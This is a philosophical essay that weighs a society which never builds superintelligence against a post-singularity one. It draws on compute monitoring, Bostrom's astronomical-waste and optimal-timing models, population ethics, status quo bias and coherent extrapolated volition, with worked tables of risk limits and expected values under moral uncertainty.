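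Superintelligence could destroy the civilisation that builds it, but at present nobody could build it from household materials. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and so much electricity that the data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors can therefore monitor chips instead of people. The same approach works for any danger that needs a rare ingredient, and it restricts most people's freedom very little. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for the genes of deadly viruses without knowing anything else about the customer.

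Narrow monitoring, like Aguirre's caps on computation, becomes less effective as technology improves. Suppose the hardware needed for a dangerous system halved every year. A project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years and fewer than eight in 14 years, which is within Yudkowsky and Soares's limit. This is presumably why they want to restrict research as well. Alexander also argues in *Introducing Plan A* that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no country can check that another is keeping its promise. He thinks stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

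Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long. Agreements between rivals rarely last, and the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for only a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. A country might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, although the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. He would accept waiting even until 2100, but only after people had given control of things like nuclear weapons to AI they could trust. This would prevent a coup while humans kept making everyday policy. The bounded society could not use this solution if that AI had to be a superintelligence.

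A delay of a few decades could therefore rely on monitoring chips, while a permanent limit would need either much wider surveillance or a halt to progress in computing. The halt might be easier to bear in the bounded society than now, because that society has already dealt with most of the poverty and disease that Alexander worries slower technology would prolong. It could stop improving its chips and still treat its patients. But it could not easily stop progress in mathematics, and someone with pencil and paper might find a way to exceed the limit with far fewer chips. To rule that out, the society would have to control what people study and publish for as long as the limit lasted.

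The post-singularity society might also involve surveillance, because a superintelligence that protected people from dangerous inventions would have to know who was making them. It could do this without any human seeing the recordings, so people could keep their secrets from neighbours, employers and the police. People who object only to being watched by other humans might prefer this to human inspectors, but those who agree with Pettit would still ask who could make the superintelligence stop watching.

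## The number of lives and the risk of the attempt

A society of ten billion healthy people could last for a million years without settling another star. Some philosophers would call that a wonderful future, while others would call it almost as great a loss as extinction. They disagree mainly about whether it matters that far more people could have lived. Anyone who prefers the larger future also has to decide how much risk to accept for it, because an attempt to build a friendly superintelligence could kill everyone.

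### Astronomical waste

With very advanced technology, the stars within our reach could support an enormous number of happy people. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) measures the loss from delay in settling them by the number of lives that go unlived in the meantime. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. If they lived for about a century each, every second of delay would mean roughly 30 trillion fewer lives, which he rounds up to 100 trillion.

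The loss is far greater if uploaded minds count as lives. Bostrom supposes that a computer built around a star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that running a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Each computer could then run 10<sup>25</sup> minds at once, and computers around all the stars in the supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup>.

These estimates are very rough, but even large errors would hardly affect the comparison. If the bounded society stays on Earth, it has one ten-trillionth of the biological population that the supercluster could support. Soares expects people of present intelligence to settle the stars eventually, but even if the bounded society filled the supercluster, it would have one person for every 10<sup>15</sup> uploads that could have lived there instead. The greatest difference in numbers therefore comes from uploading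 rather than superintelligence, and that difference would disappear if uploads were not conscious.

Bostrom advises utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, to put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries wastes a tiny part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so for them it is worth waiting ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

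Other writers often use his phrase, "astronomical waste", for a different loss. A reference entry, also titled *Astronomical waste*, distinguishes between what is lost by expanding late and what is lost by never expanding. A bounded society that stayed on Earth for a thousand years and then lifted its limit would incur only the first loss.

### Whether stagnation is a catastrophe

Goff (2025) summarises Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. Humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. If superintelligence and uploading are possible, a society that never has them counts as stagnant, however happy its people are.

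To show that this would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense as well, Bostrom needs three premises:

1. The bounded society will never reach technological maturity.
2. A mature civilisation could contain far more of what is valuable.
3. Losing that extra value forever is a catastrophe, even if nobody misses it.

Nobody can be sure that a society will never reach maturity, because later generations may lift the limit. If the chance that they do is 1% in each century, the limit would last 10,000 years on average. By Bostrom's arithmetic, such a delay is only as bad as adding 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction. On this argument, the bounded society is a catastrophe only if it can bind its descendants almost forever, for example through a world government that nobody can overthrow.

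A mature civilisation might or might not contain more value. Most of us would prefer ten billion people on Earth to a supercluster filled with machines that felt nothing. Goff notes that what counts as a flawed civilisation is necessarily subjective. We assume that the post-singularity society is friendly, so the possibility of a flawed one is a reason to be careful about attempting it, not a reason to think the good case is worse.

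The last premise is the most controversial. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* argues that preventing extinction is a priority under most ethical views, but that the importance of preventing stagnation depends heavily on which future someone values and how much. Extinction in the bounded society would take 110 good years from each of ten billion people, while stagnation would take nothing they already had.

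Suppose people had stopped inventing things 5,000 years ago and had lived in peaceful farming villages ever since. Most of us would feel that something had been lost, partly because so many of the villagers' children would have died of disease. If the villagers were as healthy as people in the bounded society, the loss would consist of lives and discoveries that none of them would miss. Some people still find that tragic, so the third premise isn't absurd, but they need a view of value that counts people who never exist.

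### How to count people

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. On the average view, it is the one with the highest wellbeing per person. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and subtracts value if its wellbeing is below that level.

We can compare these views by counting everyone who lives over a period of 14,000 years. Suppose each society has ten billion people at any time and every year of life is equally good. Then a trillion people live 140 years each in the bounded society, and 100 billion live 1,400 years each in the post-singularity society. In another version of the post-singularity society, people also create ten trillion uploads over this period, each of which does one job and ends after ten good years, so about seven billion would be running at any time. The table sets the critical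 level at 50 good years.

| | Total, in good years | Average per life | Critical-level total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded society | 140 trillion | 140 | 90 trillion |
| Post-singularity society | 140 trillion | 1,400 | 135 trillion |
| The same with short-lived uploads | 240 trillion | about 24 | −265 trillion |

On the total view, long life has no value by itself. Each society of ten billion contains 140 trillion good years, and it doesn't matter how many people share them. If later years add less to a life than earlier ones, many short lives are better than a few long ones with the same total years. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-authored by Fin Moorhouse, as one way a small, long-lived population could miss most of the possible value. For instance, if the value of a life grew with the square root of its length,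 the bounded society would have about three times the total value of the post-singularity society without uploads.

The average view gives long lives their full tenfold advantage, but adding short-lived uploads can bring the average below that of the bounded society, even though the uploads have good lives and harm nobody. This result is hard to accept, and it is the usual objection to the average view. Critical-level views have a similar problem because, in this case, they imply that a life of ten happy years is worse than no life.

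The total view has the opposite difficulty with Hanson's society of emulated workers (ems). If a year as an em is worth only 1% of a year in the bounded society, a trillion ems have as much total wellbeing as ten billion people there, and a larger number of ems have more. The total view also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent ones. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt the total view and much of the case from astronomical waste, which depends on it.

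People who hold a person-affecting view can ignore the uploads, so for them the post-singularity society keeps its nearly thirteenfold advantage in years. But on this view it is harder to say whom a permanent limit harms. As Parfit pointed out, large changes in policy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the two societies would contain different people. The founders of the limit don't make anyone born much later worse off, because those people would otherwise never have existed. But each generation could live far longer if it lifted the limit, so by keeping it, each generation harms its own members and would need a new justification for doing so.

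### Why a happy society can rate near zero

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, do almost anything they want as long as they don't harm others, and choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and artificial minds suffer little. The bounded society has fewer people, but it could have nearly everything else in this description.

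They measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.8 if having it for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. In their illustration, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on views that set an upper limit on value, but only 0.0001 on a view that sets no limit.

A society around one star scores so badly on the unlimited view because that view treats value as proportional to the resources people use well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, with about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. A civilisation that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best result, and a society around one star would achieve much less, so a score of 0.0001 is generous. Filling more space wouldn't be enough either, because they think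 the best uses of a star are probably far better than most other good uses, just as the most intense human experiences seem to be far more intense than most others. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

The unlimited view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people reject this conclusion. If value instead levels off, extra planets eventually add very little. Suppose *n* star systems full of good lives are worth *n*/(*n* + 0.25). One system is then worth 0.8, so a society that stays near its own star already has most of the possible value. Ten systems are worth 0.98, and 10<sup>22</sup> are worth almost exactly 1.

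MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many plausible views are so easy to satisfy. The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations. Humanity would then add so little that the curve would be practically straight over that range, and the common-sense utopia would again be worth almost nothing compared with the best future. A view avoids this result only if its limit is low and applies only to the difference humanity makes.

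Even then, much depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. One could apply the curve to each separately and subtract the bad from the good. If a civilisation with 10<sup>22</sup> star systems contained one system's worth of misery, its value would be about 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this kind of case to show that a near-best future is hard to reach, because it must contain almost nothing bad. But this method favours the bounded society. A small society with a thousandth of a system's worth of misery loses only about 0.004, so it would be far better than a vast civilisation that was almost perfect.

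The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the curve. On this view, a large civilisation can contain some misery and still have high value, but there is also a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good in many millions of others, adding one common-sense utopia in a single star system would raise the value of the whole civilisation from 0 (no better than extinction) to 0.8 (excellent). All of these views have uncomfortable implications, so the oddity of one isn't enough to establish another.

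MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value without anyone noticing. Suppose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. They consider, for example, that a free society might ban the most valuable goods because people think them unnatural. The bounded society could be making this mistake. They also warn that people might mistreat digital minds, which is a much greater danger where people can copy uploads.

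### How much risk a longer life is worth

Even if the post-singularity society would be better, the attempt to reach it may not be worth the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates when the attempt would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. His calculation is a version of the inequality for the better gamble in which a failed attempt has a value of zero.

Suppose people die at a constant rate *m* each year. The chance of being alive after *t* years is then *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup>, and adding up these chances over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*. At 2.5% a year, for example, people can expect another 40 years. If every year has quality *q*, they can expect *q*/*m* quality-adjusted years.

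Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> be the death rate and quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the same with it. If launching superintelligence at once kills everyone with probability *x*, people who launch it can expect (1 − *x*)*q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> quality-adjusted years. This is more than they could expect without it if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

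With 40 years against 1,400 and equal quality, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom's 40 years describes today's world, so the table also shows the limit for societies with better medicine. In the last column, people care 3% less about each successive year, a discount rate Bostrom calls medium. To include it, we add 0.03 to both death rates.

| Years left without superintelligence | Equal quality | Twice as good with it | Half as good with it | Equal quality, 3% discount |
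|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 99% | 94% | 44% |
| 110 | 92% | 96% | 84% | 21% |
| 700 | 50% | 75% | 0% | 2% |
| 1,400 | 0% | 50% | never worth it | 0% |

Better medicine hardly lowers the limit until it offers lives almost as long as superintelligence would. People in the bounded society with 110 good years ahead would still raise their life expectancy by accepting a 92% chance of dying tomorrow in exchange for the lifespan superintelligence offers. Few of them would do it, and refusing need not be irrational. They might care less about distant years, which reduces the limit to 21%, or about a future self with whom they have little in common. In that second case, the weakening psychological connections that made uploading less attractive would reduce the limit to about 31%.

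Some people might also hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. Everyone in the bounded society can live that long, so on this view superintelligence would have to make life better rather than longer. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, and he doubts that people would tire of healthy years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients wanted to go on living even when they were ill, but the study doesn't show that they would have wanted another thousand years.

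### Waiting for better medicine

The table above assumes that better medicine is already available. In today's world people would have to wait for it, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day adds up to about 3.1 billion over 50 years. Suppose the death rate stays at 2.5% a year until the medicine arrives after *T* years, and that everyone still alive then has another *L* years on average. The life expectancy of someone alive today is

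40(1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/40</sup>) + *Le*<sup>−*T*/40</sup>.

Dividing this by 1,400 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the highest risk at which launching superintelligence now would lengthen lives.

| The medicine arrives | Share alive to benefit | Limit if it gives 110 years | Limit if it gives 700 | Limit if it gives 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| In 20 years | 61% | 94% | 69% | 38% |
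| In 50 years | 29% | 96% | 84% | 69% |
| In 100 years | 8% | 97% | 93% | 89% |

Medicine could change Bostrom's result a great deal if it arrived within 20 years, but if it took a century it would hardly change the result, however good it was, because nearly everyone alive today would already be dead.

The constant death rate exaggerates the harm of waiting. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, whereas Bostrom's rate is 2.5%. His rate gives the right life expectancy but overstates how many people die early, because most people are young and will die later than it implies. If about 85% of people survive the next 20 years, as today's death toll suggests, the 38% in the table falls to about 14%. The same problem affects his estimates of how long to wait.

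Long life would also expose people to other dangers. If medicine gave everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, but the bounded society had a one in a thousand chance of destroying itself each year, life expectancy would fall to about 580 years. A superintelligence that removed this danger would be worth a risk of up to 58%.

Several of Bostrom's readers complained that he hardly examines whether medicine that slows aging might arrive without superintelligence. He does say that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, and says only that large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most people.

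The complaint is fair, but the missing probability would have to be substantial to affect the simplest rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that medicine offering 1,400 years arrives in 50 years, and that people otherwise have 40 years left. The limit falls from 97% to 94%. At a 50% chance, it falls to 83%. A good prospect of longer life matters more when people can choose the launch date, because it gives them more time to wait until the launch is safer.

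### Choosing a date

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious option, which is to launch superintelligence later. In his next model, Bostrom supposes that research steadily reduces the risk. If the risk is *p*<sub>0</sub> today and falls at a continuous rate *r*, it will be *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> after *t* years. People gain from waiting as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for those who die in the meantime. The best delay is

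*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this comes out negative. The next table uses a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best delay | Risk that remains at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 years | 32% |
| 110 | 25 years | 14% |
| 700 | 70 years | 1% |
| 1,400 | never launch | none |

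The bounded society's medicine matters much more here than in the simple rule. Its people would wait almost three times as long as we would and accept less than half the risk. If they could already live for 1,400 years, they would have no reason to launch at all under a model that counts only years of life. Bostrom argues that they might still have a reason if superintelligence would also make life much better.

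In a model based only on the people now living, the best delay gets shorter each year because the risk falls in the meantime. If the best delay is nine years today, it will be eight next year. This answers one reader's objection that the model would give the same delay every year, so that nobody would ever launch. Bostrom does warn, however, that if the people in charge are always healthy and have decades to live, each new group may prefer to wait, and a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone choosing it.

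Bostrom's later models separate the years before developers can build superintelligence from any pause after they can. He expects safety research to progress fastest early in the pause, when researchers have the real system to study, and then slow down. In many scenarios the best plan is to become able to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced the risk by another 20%. Developers launch it sooner if it passes and later if it fails. Using test results this way is more realistic than fixing a launch date in advance, but only if those in charge would act on bad results.

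When Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls to its post-singularity level as soon as superintelligence becomes possible, the best pause before launching it gets longer, but not dramatically at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, it gets much longer if the remaining danger is high. A patient person in the bounded society therefore has good reason to wait for a very safe superintelligence, while an impatient one might launch it fairly soon to enjoy the better life.

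Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off. Today this favours an early launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. The extra weight would matter less in the bounded society, where few people are ill and nobody is poor, although a healthy woman of 139 would still want superintelligence sooner than her great-grandchildren would.

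### What the calculations leave out

Bostrom's 97% figure comes from a simple model that shows only when life expectancy rises, and he told a critic that it would be highly misleading to read it as an acceptable risk. The model leaves out who gains and who loses, and it gives a person's thousandth year of life the same value as their next one. Bostrom adds that even his fuller models don't support any particular policy by themselves. A badly designed pause, for instance, could move research to less careful countries or create a system of control that is hard to dismantle.

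The critic noticed that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Suppose we could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%. By the simple rule, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Yet nearly everybody would consider killing the 97% monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

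Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead very unequal. Both points are reasonable, and they explain why the lottery is worse in some respects. But in making them, Bostrom concedes that life expectancy can't settle whether a gamble is right.

The models also treat failure as no worse than death. But a few cruel people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in servitude. If that life were as bad as the post-singularity life is good, people with 110 years left could accept a risk of at most 46%, rather than 92%. If it were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 8%.

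The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today and for considering their wellbeing rather than what they want. He expects most people to refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small chance of a catastrophe. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Häggström thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. He accuses Bostrom of making it easy to avoid responsibility for the paper's message, since readers may take it as advice to hurry, but Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what follows from one point of view.

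The last charge is only partly fair, because Bostrom states in both the paper's title and its abstract that he takes the standpoint of existing people. But his comparison with surgery suggests a broader conclusion than his models support, because a fatal operation kills only the patient, while a failed attempt at superintelligence could kill everyone.

Häggström's point about preferences is stronger, and we can include it in the simple rule. Suppose a woman in the bounded society values humanity's survival as much as *h* extra years of her own life. She should accept the gamble only if

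*x* < 1 − (110 + *h*)/(1,400 + *h*).

The limit falls from 92% to 68% if *h* is 500, and to 11% if *h* is 10,000. Her limit can fall because she wants her grandchildren to have descendants, or wants people to go on reading the books she loves, even if she doesn't hold the total view or care about filling the galaxies.

Someone who holds the total view would go further. For them, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify ten million years of delay, so they would wait as long as researchers could still make superintelligence safer. But if the choice were between launching now and staying on Earth forever, they would accept almost any risk, because ten billion people are a tiny fraction of those who could live. Their advice to the bounded society therefore depends less on how happy its people are than on whether it could still choose to build superintelligence later.

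## Whose judgement should decide

A hedonist, a follower of Pettit and someone who holds the total view could agree on every fact about the two societies and still disagree about which is better, because each uses a different standard. Another approach is to ask whose judgement should count. We might trust people alive now, the people who would live in each society, judges who know both ways of life, or ourselves after we had thought the matter through completely.

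### What people want now

People alive now have a strong claim to decide, since they would bear the risks. But people tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which experimenters randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About half the students should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

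The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't a mistake. Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for the mistake of judging an option to be better because it is the existing state of affairs. Fondness is less likely to explain another of their examples, in which people imagined inheriting money and chose between four kinds of investment. An investment became much more popular when people were told that a large part of the money was already in it, even though switching cost almost nothing.

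This bias arises partly because people mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Someone leaving the bounded society would lose things she can picture, such as a job where people need her, and gain things she can't. We don't live in either society, but the bounded one is much more like our own, so the bias probably makes us favour it too.

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, as nearly everyone does, they have to believe that our present intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were at one. Anyone who believes we are should explain why, and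 if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to replace our clothes and doorways. Evolution probably gave us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. But it is less likely to have given us the best level of intelligence. Larger brains used to require scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but conditions have changed. Evolution also favours whatever helps people reproduce, whether or not it makes them happy.

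Bostrom and Ord strengthen the test with a story about a chemical that gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent this. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned, so we should approve of giving them the therapy too.

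The reversal test also applies to lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but it did not want to shorten the present lifespan. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council should have argued that the present maximum is best. A woman in the bounded society who rejects lifespans of both 80 and 1,400 years would likewise have to explain why 140 is about right, especially since people today tend to think 80 is about right.

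However, the test is less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. If the best lifespan were 300 years, 150 would be better than 140, but 1,400 might be worse than either. Superintelligence is also a new and more powerful kind of mind, not just a large increase in people's own intelligence. Someone can oppose it because they believe people can control minds only up to a certain level of intelligence. This is a valid reason for a limit just below the dangerous level, but the bounded society would need another reason for anything stricter.

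A further objection is that people may be unable to undo the change. Suppose the bounded society is worth 100, and a change is equally likely to be worth 150 or 40. If people can go back, they should try it, because they will either keep the 150 or return to 100, which averages 125 before subtracting any losses from trying it. If they can't go back, the average is 95 and they should stay. Someone who refuses the change only when it can't be undone isn't biased.

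Bostrom and Ord do discuss risk, pointing out that unforeseen consequences can be good as well as bad. A tribe of early hominids deciding whether to become as intelligent as us could not have foreseen music or poetry. This is a good reply to someone who counts only the unexpected losses, but it doesn't address irreversibility, which gives people a reason to find out more before they act even if the possible gains and losses are equally large. Waiting also has irreversible consequences for people who die in the meantime.

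The reversal test therefore weakens the case for treating present preferences as final, but it doesn't show what should replace them. It gives the bounded society good reason to lengthen lives and raise intelligence gradually, but much less reason to build a superintelligence.

### What each population would prefer

We could instead ask the people who would live in each society whether they were glad to live there. A study of electricity customers in California, which Bostrom and Ord also cite, suggests that most might prefer their own society. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with reliable service chose what they had, as did 58% of the group with cheaper, unreliable service. Only 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

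The political theorist Jon Elster studied a related problem, adaptive preferences, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People have adaptive preferences when they stop wanting something because they can't get it, usually without noticing why. Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen have worried about very poor women who have learned to expect so little that they report being satisfied.

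Both of our populations could have adaptive preferences. People in the bounded society might decide that 140 years is plenty and that greater minds would be dull company. People in the post-singularity society might decide that governing themselves had always been a chore. Either group could be right, but if 95% of people would approve of their society whether or not it was the better one, we can't use their approval to judge which is better. Counting votes across both societies wouldn't help, because the post-singularity society could win by copying uploads who like it there.

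Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, so we can't dismiss a preference just because circumstances shaped it. Elster distinguishes the fox from a person who deliberately learns to enjoy what is possible. He also thinks we have less reason to suspect a preference if the person was free to do otherwise. By this standard, someone who could enter a reserve but chooses to stay outside gives better evidence than someone in the bounded society who has never had an alternative. But a superintelligence might have persuaded her to stay outside, and an ordinary observer might be unable to tell.

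People's complaints about their society are more informative than their approval. If people who grew up in a society and have strong reasons to adapt to it still feel that something is missing, they have probably noticed a real fault. But Elster observes that people sometimes want things because they can't have them, so this evidence is also imperfect. For example, a young man in the bounded society might long for superintelligence mainly because it is illegal.

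### Judges who know both lives

John Stuart Mill thought that only people who have experienced two pleasures can say which is better. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly all of these people would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. If a satisfied pig disagreed with Socrates, Mill would discount its opinion because it has experienced only its own kind of pleasure.

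By Mill's standard, nobody is competent to compare our two societies, since neither exists. If people in the bounded society went on to build a friendly superintelligence, those who remembered their old lives could become judges, but only after making the change we want them to judge. A society that stayed bounded would never produce any judges.

A 300-year-old with an ordinary human mind could tell us whether life becomes boring after 200 years, and we would understand her answer. It would be much harder to learn from someone with a mind greater than ours, for reasons the philosopher L. A. Paul sets out in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her sense, an experience is transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it and it changes what you care about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say it is wonderful,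 that you can't understand it as a human and that they would never go back. You can't tell from what they say whether being a vampire would be good for someone like you or whether becoming one simply makes people like it.

Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover who you would become. This is a reasonable way to choose for yourself, but a poor way to choose for ten billion people, because many of them don't want to find out.

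Perhaps a superintelligence could enhance a volunteer's mind and then reverse the change so that she could report back. In Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), an operation makes a man with an intellectual disability into a genius, but the effect wears off. He remembers how great he thought Milton was, but when he picks up *Paradise Lost* he can't understand it. The volunteer could similarly report that the experience had felt marvellous, which would be useful evidence for a hedonist. But she couldn't explain what she had understood or why it mattered, and a list theorist would need to know both. If she kept the enhanced mind, she would know the answer but couldn't make us understand it.

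A series of judges might do better if each compared two minds that differ only slightly. But if there are 20 comparisons and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 36%. The errors might also consistently favour the changed mind, because each change could make people a little too pleased with having changed. Competent judges could settle whether long lives stay enjoyable, but for these reasons they probably couldn't settle whether greater minds are worth having.

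### What people would want after full reflection

The remaining candidate is our own judgement, with better information and more time to think. This standard doesn't require objective facts about value. As MacAskill notes, someone who doubts that such facts exist can still care about what they would prefer after an ideal process of reflection.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a version of this standard for all of humanity. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky also imagines people developing together, because they learn from one another.

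The volition is coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky considers how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so one that is strong and settled among 10% of people might outweigh one that is weak and confused among 60%. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our wiser selves would be horrified by a world full of uploads, that might be enough to stop it, but making everyone upload would require much wider agreement. He wants to leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made.

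Working out what billions of people would want under these conditions would be very hard. Yudkowsky considers the task hopeless for ordinary software and assumes that a generally intelligent AI would do it, perhaps using a detailed model of each person's mind. That AI would probably have to be a superintelligence, so the bounded society could not consult it before deciding whether to build it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* treats Yudkowsky's proposal as too difficult for a first advanced AI and suggests giving that AI a more limited task. Once people were out of immediate danger, they could attempt the full calculation with a later AI. This order makes the problem a little easier, but people would still have to decide to build very powerful machines before they had the answer.

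People could try to approximate full reflection through public debate or citizens' assemblies. But Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, others who overrule him should not claim to be following his real wishes. On this view, neither a government that bans superintelligence nor a company that builds it could justify its decision by saying that protesters would agree if they were wiser.

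Even full reflection might not produce agreement. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a randomly filled board in a mathematical game would develop. With enough knowledge, the hunter-gatherer might come to share the scientist's interest, but it isn't clear that *he* ever wanted this. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill said he was very unsure how far people would converge. Large groups might come to agree, or everyone might end up with a different view.

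According to Arbital, an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal should leave alone whatever people don't agree about. This works for pizza toppings, since everyone can choose their own, but not for whether superintelligence exists, since the outcome is the same for everyone.

### Deciding without agreement

None of these judges can settle the matter in advance, so people have to act while unsure which moral view is right. One method is to treat moral views like uncertain facts. We give each view a credence, which is how likely we think it is to be correct, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

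Suppose the bounded society has three options. It can launch superintelligence now, with a 30% chance that everyone dies. It can wait a century while research cuts that risk to 10%, but with a 30% chance that the limit becomes permanent and nobody ever launches. Or it can decide never to launch. The table gives invented scores for each option on three moral views. The first view counts only present people. They want longer lives but fear the gamble, and some of them would survive to see a safer launch. The second gives most weight to people governing themselves. On the third, the total view, a successful launch is worth a million and a permanent bounded society is worth 100.

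| Moral view | Credence | Launch now | Wait a century | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 45% | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Self-government | 45% | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total view | 10% | 700,000 | 630,000 | 100 |
| Expected value | | about 70,000 | about 63,000 | 78 |

Launching now has the highest expected value, although we are 90% confident in views that favour waiting. The total view decides the result because it assigns much larger values than the other views do. Even if we reduced our credence in it to one in a thousand and split the rest equally among the others, launching now would still have the highest expected value, by about 735 to 715. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many think it shows that something is wrong with the method.

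The problem may be that all the scores are on one scale. Nobody knows how many happy uploads are worth as much as a society's power to govern itself. We could instead rescale the scores so that the best option on each view gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The expected values are then 25 for launching now, 94 for waiting and 45 for never launching. But giving every view the same range is also a choice, and someone who holds the total view will object that it hides how much is at stake.

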